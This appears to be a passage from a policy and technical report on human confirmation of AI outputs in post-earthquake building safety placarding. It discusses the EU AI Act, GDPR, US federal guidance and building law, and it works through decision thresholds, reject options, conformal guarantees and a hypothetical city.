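| **(b) Stay aware of automation bias** | Remembering that a proposed green makes a crack easier to overlook |
| **(c) Interpret the output correctly** | Knowing that "30 per cent damaged" is a share of pixels, not a chance of collapse |
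| **(d) Disregard, override or reverse the output** | Posting red where the program proposed green |
| **(e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state** | Halting the program after a run of wrong greens |

Clause (b) is weak, because experiments have found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. A provider might try to comply with an on-screen warning, but paragraph 1 still requires effective oversight, so a regulator could reject a warning known to make no difference. Clause (e) is also limited, because stopping a placard program prevents new placards but leaves the wrong ones on doors until someone withdraws them.

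None of these clauses requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect. A program that issued placards immediately might satisfy clause (d) if an engineer could withdraw them. The article does not prescribe confirmation, though a regulator could still demand it on the grounds that no other form of oversight is proportionate to the risk.

Paragraph 5 requires human confirmation, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

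A similar rule for buildings would have the same gap as the volunteers' check in Venezuela, because people would review the "dangerous" labels but not the "safe" ones.

Other articles of the AI Act could expose a poor program before anyone relies on it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that providers must test a high-risk system against measures and probability thresholds that they set beforehand. They must declare its accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce it. The data must suit the place where people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. This should count against a program trained mostly on data from American hurricanes and sold for use after Italian earthquakes.

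However, these articles set no minimum sensitivity. They also do not expressly require anyone to test the program and the inspector together, so a city could receive every document the Act requires and still not know how many incorrect green tags its inspectors would catch.

### Does the Act cover building-damage AI?

A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, or if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. A damage map or placard program is not such a product, so it is high-risk only if its intended use is listed. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe the list as exhaustive. They also state that a provider cannot avoid the classification just by requiring human involvement.

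The entry on emergencies is the most relevant to damage maps. It covers systems that dispatch emergency first response services or set priorities for dispatching them. According to the draft, these services may include search, rescue and evacuation organisations, so a map that ranks collapsed blocks for rescue crews seems to be covered. A program that only monitors seismic activity is not covered, because it is not used to decide where anyone goes.

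Many damage maps fall between these cases. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives two wildfire examples. A system that predicts a fire's path and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people make the decision. A system that interprets risk data before a probable emergency is exempt if analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the priorities, because its work is only preparatory. A map with the instruction "search here first" resembles the high-risk system. A map that shows only the damaged share of each footprint has a stronger case for exemption, although it too may determine where crews go if the commander has nothing else to consult.

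Maps for dispatching building inspectors are harder to classify. The draft largely leaves the definition of first response services to national law, and suggests checking whether a service provides immediate help where life, health or property is at direct risk. Inspectors who arrive two or three days later may not count as a first response service.

A placard program does not dispatch anyone, so the emergency entry does not fit. The entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list blocks of flats. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes a system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges, because a failure could leave people on a bridge as it collapses. A placard program has much the same purpose, but for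 homes instead of roads.

It might fall under this entry if it judged a damaged pumping station or substation, but even that is uncertain. The Commission excludes robots that patrol heating plants on the ground that they can only detect problems, yet it includes the bridge system, of which the same could be said.

A program that only proposes placards probably would not be high-risk under the entry on eligibility for essential public assistance, even where a red placard entitles a family to help with rent and the program therefore influences who gets it. That entry concerns the evaluation of people, and a placard program evaluates buildings. This reading relies on an analogy with the neighbouring entry on credit, from which the Commission excludes systems that assess only the collateral for a loan. By the same analogy, a program that also decided who receives rent support would be high-risk.

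The Act therefore probably covers some maps for rescuers and leaves out most placard programs, although a wrong green placard can also kill people. The guidelines are a draft, and courts may read the entries differently. The Commission can also add uses to the list, within the Act's limits.

### Dates and exceptions

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons.

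Providers that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, are presumed to comply with the duties it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk AI had come out, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for effective human oversight. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly gave providers more time and left excessive demands in place. Residents of an earthquake zone might instead object that they will wait longer for the Act's protection.

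A provider that lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep supplying the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For systems intended for public authorities, the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030. Retraining a damage classifier after each earthquake might count as a significant change, depending on how much the new version differs.

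Article 46, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, also makes an exception for emergencies. When lives are in imminent danger, civil protection authorities may start using a high-risk system without prior authorisation, but they must request it during or straight after use. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard its results, although a family may already have returned home on the basis of those results.

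### Decisions about buildings and decisions about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A government could therefore pass a law to permit automatic placards.

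A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs it. For a decision to fall outside the article, European data protection regulators require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on the score. A placard proposed by software might also count as an automated decision if inspectors almost always sign it.

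A placard is less clearly a decision about a person. The GDPR covers information that relates to an identifiable person, and a crack in a column does not obviously do so. In a 2007 opinion, EU regulators gave the example of a house's value, which on its own describes an object but becomes personal data when an authority uses it to calculate the owner's tax. Similarly, a red placard on a family's house determines whether the family may live there. The argument is weaker for a block of sixty flats if the program never handles the residents' names, and weaker still for an empty office owned by a company.

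### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under it, AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as safety, health or access to housing. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people who are harmed a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place.

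Like Article 14, the memorandum does not require a person to confirm every output. It also allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, which an official could easily argue the day after an earthquake.

If FEMA used a program's damage estimates to decide which families receive aid, the program could be high-impact under the memorandum. The memorandum would not cover a city that used the same estimates to post placards, because a city is not a federal agency. Even federal officials might argue that the inspector's visit, not the program's output, was the principal basis for the decision.

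### Who may post a placard

Building law has required a human decision for much longer, though it doesn't mention AI. Many Californian towns have adopted versions of a model ordinance that defines a safety assessment as "a visual, non-destructive examination" of a building. The ordinance authorises the building official and their representatives to post placards, and nobody else may remove or alter them. A town can deputise engineers as representatives, but it has no obvious way to give a program the same authority.

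The ordinance is less clear about inspectors who work remotely, since a person looking at photographs is also making a visual examination. California's liability rules may discourage remote inspection. State law protects volunteer engineers from negligence claims over inspections of homes and public buildings made "at the scene" of a declared emergency, within 30 days. A volunteer who confirms placards from another city may not be protected.

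In New Zealand, a 2019 amendment to the Building Act lets officials order assessments, put up notices and keep people out of buildings in areas that an authority designates after an emergency. The Act gives these powers to people. New Zealand's customs law expressly allows computers to make decisions, but the emergency provisions for buildings appear to have no such clause. A court might therefore find that a notice issued by a program alone had no legal force.

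Italy separates the inspection from the decision. Trained technicians visit the building, fill in a national form called AeDES and choose one of six results, including "usable", "unusable" and "needs further investigation". The mayor then issues the order that closes an unsafe building. The mayor, who has probably not seen the building, is therefore already confirming the judgement of people who have. If a program replaced the technicians, the mayor would still sign the order, but nobody involved would have visited the building.

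None of these three systems clearly permits a program to post placards on its own. Their rules are more open to remote confirmation, because they are stricter about who has authority than about what evidence that person must have seen.

### When the signature is wrong

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people are often unable to provide the oversight that such policies require, and argued that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them. For example, if a city buys a program that misses a quarter of dangerous buildings, the mayor could reassure a councillor who asks about the misses by saying that an engineer signs every placard. The councillor would still not know how many of those misses the engineer will catch.

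The engineer may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. After an accident, responsibility falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn of an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

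Instructions for use could make this worse. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. A provider might tell inspectors to examine every photograph closely, while the city gives them two minutes per building. An inspector who wrongly signed off a building as green would then have broken an instruction that no inspector had time to follow.

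Supporters of oversight reply that someone must be answerable for the decision, and *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) lists accountability among the main arguments for assigning oversight to people. After the CTV building collapsed, the Royal Commission could ask the officers why they had confirmed the green placard. A program's log would record what the program proposed, but not why people trusted it.

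This is a good reason to have a named person, but that person should not necessarily take all the blame. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. However, it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business, and it does not treat information alone as a product. The maker of a free damage map might avoid liability on either ground.

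Residents are also protected if they can appeal to a person who has the power to change the result. Appeals after the 1999 Marmara earthquake changed many damage classes. This protection works best for families who are kept out of sound homes, because they know what they have lost. A family in a green-placarded block with hidden damage has no apparent reason to appeal. The AI Act's right to an explanation covers decisions based on most listed high-risk systems, but not those under the critical infrastructure entry. If placard programs came under the Act through that entry, residents would not have this right.

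Green proposes that an agency be required to justify using the algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Gaube and colleagues would also judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. Under such a rule, the city in the example would have to measure how many of the program's misses its engineers catch.

Gathering this evidence takes time, and people also die when there are too few inspectors and no program to help them. But a city can do most of the testing before an earthquake, and can meanwhile use the program to decide which buildings to inspect first. Green's criticism is a good reason not to let a city use the inspector's signature to excuse the program's misses until someone has measured how many the inspector catches. Building law would require an inspector even without the program, so the criticism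 gives little reason to remove the inspector.

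## How should a confirmation rule be designed?

The law mostly leaves authorities to decide which of a program's outputs a person must confirm, and how. A good first step is to estimate the harm each kind of mistake would do, because that determines how sure anyone should be before treating a building as safe.

### A decision threshold based on costs

Suppose a program estimates that a block of twenty flats is dangerous with probability p. If the authority clears the block, the expected cost is p × C(miss). If it closes the block, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). Closing is cheaper when

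p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives this threshold and notes that it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

This example of the formula uses invented prices. Closing the block for ten days, until an engineer can evaluate it in detail, costs €20,000 in shelter. If the block is dangerous and people move back in, there is a 1 per cent chance that an aftershock destroys it in those ten days and kills ten of them. At €5 million per life, the expected loss is €500,000. Leaving the block open saves the €20,000 for shelter, so C(miss) is €480,000. The threshold is 20,000 ÷ 500,000, or 4 per cent, so the authority should close even a block with only a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous.

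The saving on shelter matters because all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that the cost table in a well-known dataset on German bank loans mistakenly uses different baselines. It assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases.

The threshold rises as the danger falls. If the chance that an aftershock destroys the block falls to 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is €50,000 and the threshold rises to 40 per cent.

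The program's probabilities also have to fit the city's base rate. If only the base rate differs from the training data, Elkan's correction amounts to

odds in the city = program's odds × (base-rate odds in the city ÷ base-rate odds in the training data)

In SeisMLLM-1K, the collection of photographs with placard colours, 57 per cent of buildings are red. Suppose a program trained on it gives a building a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, in a city where only 7 per cent of buildings are unsafe. Correcting for this difference lowers the probability to 2.4 per cent, which moves it from far above the 4 per cent threshold to below it. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a simpler method, which tries many thresholds on cases with known answers and keeps the one whose errors do the least total harm. This method does not need correct probabilities, but the cases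 have to resemble those in the new city.

### When the program should ask a person

A program that can also defer cases to a person needs two thresholds. C. K. Chow described the best rule for declining to answer in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version in which the program should defer when the expected loss from its answer is at least as high as the loss from deferring.

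Suppose an inspector can visit the block the next day for €3,000, whatever they find. The cheapest choice depends on the probability of danger and how reliable the inspector is.

| Cheapest choice | If the inspector is always right | If the inspector misses one dangerous building in ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear the block without a visit** | Below 0.6% | Below 0.7% |
| **Send the inspector** | 0.6% to 85% | 0.7% to 25% |
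| **Keep it closed until a detailed evaluation** | Above 85% | Above 25% |

An inspector's mistakes hardly affect the lower threshold but greatly reduce the upper one. When a block is probably dangerous, a quick visit by an inspector is worse than waiting for an engineer, because the inspector might wrongly reopen the block.

These thresholds depend on accurate probability estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. With separate thresholds, a placard program could require much stronger evidence for "safe" than for "dangerous".

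*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a program to decline to judge a case. The case may be ambiguous, such as a crack close to the limit between two damage classes, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A program's confidence usually falls in ambiguous cases, but it may stay high for a type of building missing from its training data. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that the classical methods for deciding when to decline address only errors on familiar kinds of data.

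*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested how well 16 methods for declining uncertain cases handled unfamiliar pictures. In one test, classifiers trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothes. When set to decline about 1 per cent of ordinary cases, none of the methods declined all the unfamiliar ones. When set to decline 30 per cent, 11 of the 16 accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures in two of the three tests. A cautious setting can therefore catch most unfamiliar cases, but it sends many more ordinary ones to people. A block with a crushed ground floor under an intact roof may be harder to catch than a picture of clothes among digits, because from above it looks like an ordinary building.

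A program can also learn which cases to decide itself and which to pass to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a second component that decides when to defer, using examples of the expert's past decisions. The program can then keep a difficult case if the expert is more likely to get it wrong. However, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, object that most such methods assume the expert is equally reliable at all times, whereas people get tired. Their own method also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. After an earthquake, nobody would have that record in time, because it may take weeks to discover that a green placard was wrong.

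### What a statistical guarantee covers

Conformal methods set a threshold using calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that the program did not train on. They can guarantee an average error rate however the program works inside. Applied to dangerous buildings, the method of Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses the least cautious threshold for which

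(missed calibration buildings + 1) ÷ (calibration buildings + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The calibration buildings are all dangerous, and to meet a target of 1 per cent the program may miss at most nine out of 999, or none out of 99. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit how much of a growth a program missed in images of the gut. They set a target of 10 per cent, and the program missed an average of 9.9 per cent over 1,000 trials.

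The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new ones are statistically interchangeable. It also holds only on average over many such sets of cases, so the miss rate in one city may exceed the target. Related methods limit the chance of this, but they need more cases. By the rule of three, ruling out a miss rate above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence requires about 300 dangerous buildings with none missed.

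Domain shift breaks the assumption. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calibrated a tumour detector with images from some hospitals and found that the guarantee failed at others. It also failed when they changed the share of images that showed tumours. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored it. Even without a shift, their program for skin lesions met its target overall but fell short of it on melanoma, the most dangerous class, and exceeded it on harmless moles.

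A guarantee may also be nearly useless when there are only two possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a program could meet a 90 per cent target by answering "either" in 90 per cent of cases and being wrong in all the others.

The size of the failure is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight business forecasting tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The methods were supposed to produce sets of predictions that included the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The success rate fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another, although standard tests detected a shift in all eight. In the worst cases the models became more confident as they became less accurate, so a rule that sent only uncertain cases to a person would have missed those errors.

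Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, set thresholds for a car detector in one condition and tested them in another. Some thresholds set in clear weather failed in rain, even though the usual measure of how well the detector separated correct from incorrect detections did not fall. Thresholds that still met the target in the new condition rejected most of the correct detections. When the researchers treated each recording, rather than each frame, as independent, they had too little data to tell whether the thresholds met the target. Buildings damaged by the same earthquake are not fully independent either, so they raise the same problem.

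An average error rate can also hide the cases in which people most need help. Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, tested a program that checks whether a surgeon has exposed the right structures before clipping them in a gallbladder operation. Three experts had rated each video. The researchers set the program to falsely confirm 10 per cent of videos showing inadequate exposure on average, but it confirmed 8 of the 39 (21 per cent) that only one expert had accepted.

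Xiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, among rules with the same average rate of false confirmations, the rule that confirms more adequate videos than any other also wrongly confirms more disputed ones, because these look most like adequate videos. A stricter threshold that protected disputed videos too reduced the false confirmations from eight to two, but the share of adequate videos that the program confirmed in time fell from 35 to 10 per cent. For buildings, the disputed cases would probably be blocks with a few cracked columns.

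An authority could recalibrate a placard program within days of an earthquake. If 5 per cent of buildings are dangerous and inspectors recognise nine in ten of them, about 2,200 visits to randomly chosen buildings would provide 99 calibration cases. The guarantee would then cover only the kinds of danger inspectors can recognise.

### An invented city

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 buildings, 5,000 are dangerous, and inspectors can make 3,000 visits a day. The city's program, with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, flags 4,750 dangerous buildings and 9,500 safe ones. The 85,750 buildings it does not flag include 250 dangerous ones.

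| Rule | Dangerous buildings cleared |
|---|---|
| **The program clears every building it does not flag** | 250 |
| **Inspectors visit all buildings, and either party can keep one closed. Inspectors miss 10% of the program's misses** | 25 |
| **The same, but inspectors miss 40% of the program's misses** | 100 |
| **Inspectors visit all buildings and can cancel the program's warnings. They miss 10% of dangerous buildings** | 500 |
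| **Inspectors visit all buildings without a program. They miss 10% of dangerous buildings** | 500 |

The figure of 25 is based on the assumption that the program and the inspectors make unrelated mistakes, and the figure of 100 allows for some shared mistakes. The last two rows are equal because an inspector who can cancel any warning decides every case alone. The program adds no safety in that case, although it can still help decide which buildings to visit first.

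Letting either party keep a building closed leaves many disagreements to resolve. Even if inspectors recognise every safe building, they will disagree with 9,975 of the warnings: the 9,500 false alarms and 475 dangerous buildings where they see nothing wrong. If those cases go to a second engineer, a hundred engineers each doing four detailed evaluations a day would need 25 days. They would also make mistakes. If they wrongly cleared one in five of the 475, another 95 dangerous buildings would get green placards, raising the total from 25 to 120.

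The city could shorten this queue by making the program attach a reason to each warning. An inspector could then cancel a warning by disproving that reason, for example by finding that a supposed hole in the roof is a blue tarpaulin. If inspectors cancelled four in five of the false alarms this way, 2,375 cases would remain, or six days' work.

### Rules with some experimental support

No one has tested a confirmation rule on earthquake placards. The best evidence comes from breast screening and laboratory experiments, and it supports four rules.

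**The program may raise an alarm but may not clear a building.** Both Swedish mammography studies, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, followed this rule with good results. In ScreenTrustCAD, combining the program's alarms with those of two radiologists led to 269 cancer diagnoses, compared with 250 for the radiologists alone and 246 for the program alone. The rule also guards against confident errors, because a building that the program wrongly rates as safe still gets a visit.

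**The inspector should judge the building before seeing the program's verdict.** The British eye-tracking experiment directly supports this order. When readers could see a cancer-detection program's marks, they found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. The inspector could enter a colour in a phone app, which would then reveal the program's verdict. After that, the inspector could change green to red, but not red to green.

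However, the order of visits can reveal the automated verdict to inspectors. If they visit all 14,250 flagged buildings first, they will know that every building on their list is flagged, and later that none is. The city could instead send inspectors to a randomly chosen unflagged building on one visit in five. Visiting all the flagged buildings would then take six days instead of five.

**Inspectors get test cases with known answers.** Of the unflagged buildings, 1 in 343 is dangerous, so an inspector who makes 13 visits a day would see one about every 26 working days. That is too few to judge how well the inspector finds them. Airports have the same problem, so they insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Test cases may also keep inspectors alert. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped volunteers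 find rare targets afterwards.

A city could send each of its roughly 230 inspectors to one dangerous building that engineers had already evaluated. This would take less than a tenth of one day's visits and measure a 10 per cent miss rate to within about 4 percentage points. The most useful test buildings are those the program missed, because the joint miss rate depends on how inspectors judge them.

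Recording what the inspector examined also helps. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) inserted errors into financial documents and had one AI model check another's work. In almost every review, the reviewing model checked either nothing or everything. In one comparison, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed the error. People may behave differently, but a log of which photographs inspectors opened and which basements they visited would show whether they miss damage in the places they examine or never look there.

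**Disagreements go to a second engineer who gets more evidence.** In the London study of arbitration, the arbitrators dismissed many cancers that the program had correctly flagged. A second engineer who just looks at the same façade for longer could easily make the same mistake. One who sees the drawings, goes inside or has part of the ceiling removed is more likely to find out which judgment was right.

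### Rules that rest mainly on reasoning

The person who confirms should have information that the program lacks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that designers should first ask what reference information a judgement needs and whether the system's own records can supply it, and only then decide who checks and how often. For a placard, the missing information is usually inside or behind the building, so confirmation should normally require a visit. A second program that sees the same photographs is a poor substitute. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that agreement among models does not by itself control risk.

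Both the program and the inspector should be allowed to answer "unknown". Robinson and colleagues report that HASTE marked about 3,000 buildings in Venezuela as unknown because of cloud. If the form had offered only "damaged" and "undamaged", someone would have had to guess. The three officers at the CTV building might also have chosen "unknown", since they knew they needed an engineer but thought a yellow placard would close the building. The answer helps only if it leads to another visit. A hurried inspector could use it to avoid difficult decisions, so the authority should monitor how often each inspector chooses it.

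The authority should limit how many cases each person confirms in a day. Chemical plants have similar limits for alarms, and EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, treats about one every ten minutes as a manageable long-term average. Nobody has established the right number for placards. The 13 inspections a day at Northridge measure people's output, not their accuracy. If the queue grows too long, the remaining buildings should stay unconfirmed instead of turning green by default.

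Finally, someone should check cases in which the inspector agrees with the program. When an inspector accepts the program's error, there is no disagreement to investigate, so only an independent check can find the error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends recording four outcomes of a review: the person corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct output, or escalates an unclear case.

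Such checks have limited power. In the invented city, inspectors and the program might agree that about 85,500 buildings are safe, when either 25 or 100 of these are dangerous. An audit of 1,000 of them would probably find one dangerous building at most in either case, so it could not tell the two apart. It could reveal a much worse failure, because if the program had found only 31 per cent of dangerous buildings, as one did in İslahiye, and inspectors had missed 40 per cent of the rest, the audit would find about 16 dangerous buildings.

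The random visits to unflagged buildings would give an earlier warning. By the time inspectors had seen all the flagged buildings, they would also have visited about 3,600 unflagged ones. About 10 of these would be dangerous if the sensitivity were 95 per cent, and more than 100 if it were 31 per cent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food aid, found a similar benefit. With perfect detection of the errors that AI could find, 21 jurisdictions met their target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 did if people also reviewed some of the others. When the AI detected fewer errors, the numbers were 17 and 25.

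Somebody must also have the time and skill to interpret these results, and an inspector at the door can't do that as well as correct single outputs. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes an exercise with a program that grades damage in drone images. It concludes that oversight needs a data manager skilled in machine learning and "is not a casual glance at the output". Gaube and colleagues likewise separate the people who correct single outputs from those who watch the system over time and can have it retrained or redesigned.

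### The cost of waiting

Visiting the flagged buildings takes about five days, and visiting all 100,000 takes 34. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) says that each inspection decision in Venezuela has a family waiting to learn whether it can sleep at home. During the wait, people who are afraid to go home may sleep in cars, tents or crowded flats. Others go back without permission, some of them to dangerous buildings.

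The number of aftershocks per day falls roughly in inverse proportion to the days since the earthquake. On that pattern, nearly half of the aftershocks between day 1 and day 34 strike by day 5. An inspection on day 30 may therefore come too late to prevent much harm.

One in three flagged buildings is dangerous, which is a strong reason to let warnings take effect before anyone confirms them. At the invented prices, keeping a flagged block empty for ten days costs €20,000 and avoids an expected loss of about €167,000. For an unflagged block, where the risk is 0.29 per cent, the same ten days avoid an expected loss of only about €1,500, so ordering everyone out of unflagged buildings until an inspector arrived would do more harm than good.

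The same arithmetic counts against the rule that a program may not clear buildings. An unflagged building has a 0.29 per cent risk of being dangerous, which is below the 0.6 per cent at which a visit pays for itself, so the city could save money by letting the program issue green placards. The case for a visit depends on doubts about the 0.29 per cent. If the program's sensitivity were 31 per cent, as in İslahiye, 3.9 per cent of the unflagged buildings would be dangerous, six times the level at which a visit is worthwhile. The average may also hide a group of buildings with a much higher risk. If all 250 missed buildings were among 5,000 concrete blocks with shops on the ground floor, one in 20 of those blocks would be dangerous, which is enough to justify closing them, and the other unflagged buildings would need no visit.

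A city can let people use an unflagged building without giving it a green placard, tell them that nobody has inspected it, and explain which signs of damage to look for. It can send inspectors first to the types of building that the program is likely to misjudge. The city then avoids promising that a building is safe when it does not know. This is still a compromise, because some residents will treat "not yet inspected" as permission and others will stay outside for weeks.

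*Physics-Informed Feature Fusion and Structural Metadata Integration for Transferable Post-Earthquake Damage Classification* (2026) simulated the recovery of 80 concrete buildings, some of which had sensors. It assumed that automatic tagging takes a tenth as long as manual inspection, so it is not evidence that tagging is that fast. When estimating the time saved, a real authority would also have to count the time needed to settle false alarms.

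### Decisions a machine may make alone

Some decisions need no confirmation because people can easily correct them. A program can choose the order of visits, provided every building stays on the list. It can also estimate how much rubble a city must remove. UNDP's first estimate for Venezuela was 1.2 million tonnes, and by mid-July better images and field checks had raised it to 2.1 million. Planners could still start work with the first figure, though it was far too low, and revise it later.

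Screening for diabetic eye disease is a harder case, because a program does tell people they are clear. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting them. The FDA has since cleared other such programs, including EyeArt. In the trial that supported the 2018 decision, which enrolled 900 people at ten clinics, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87 per cent, meaning it missed about one case in eight, and a specificity of 91 per cent.

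That was acceptable for reasons that mostly do not apply to placards. The disease usually develops slowly, and patients are tested again in a year, so the later test can catch what the earlier one missed. The clinics use specified cameras and trained staff. If the photographs are too poor, the program gives no result and the clinic refers the patient to a specialist. Many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. A family in a wrongly cleared building may not get a second assessment before the next aftershock, and the photographs of the building may come from anyone's phone.

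Aviation rules go further and require people to obey the machine. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and can instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In July 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while the system instructed them to climb. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo plane that was descending as its own system had instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow the system even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

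When a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction, the pilots have only seconds to act, and the system has more recent information than the air traffic controller. It also coordinates the two aircraft, so if one crew disobeys, the other's correct response can fail. Obeying a false alarm does little harm, since the aircraft soon returns to its previous height. A program that warns people to leave a building has some of the same advantages. But collision avoidance is not an argument for clearing buildings automatically, because pilots may not ignore the controller or stop looking out of the window just because the system is silent.

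### What credit should an inspector get?

Engineers at chemical plants have long had to estimate how often human checks fail. In layer of protection analysis, a common method in process safety, they estimate how often a dangerous event would start and multiply this by the chance that each safeguard fails. For example, if a tank would overfill once in ten years without a safeguard, and an operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the flow one time in ten, the tank overfills once in a hundred years.

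Engineers usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. They may use this figure only if the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do and there is enough time to do it. Some guidance allows a lower failure rate for simple actions with ample time. But IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, allows engineers to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, and many operator alarms depend on such a system.

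The safeguard must also be independent of the fault it is meant to catch. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. The operators' alarms relied on the same gauge, so they never sounded. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the overflowing petrol exploded. Similarly, an inspector who confirms a placard from the program's own photographs cannot catch an error caused by damage the photographs don't show.

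By this standard, a cautious planner who has not yet tested the inspectors should assume at most the reduction from 250 dangerous buildings to 25 in the invented city. If inspectors miss 40 per cent of the program's misses, the number falls only to 100. Even the tenfold reduction may be too optimistic, because it is based on people responding to an alarm, whereas inspectors checking a building the program has rated as safe must notice the danger without one.
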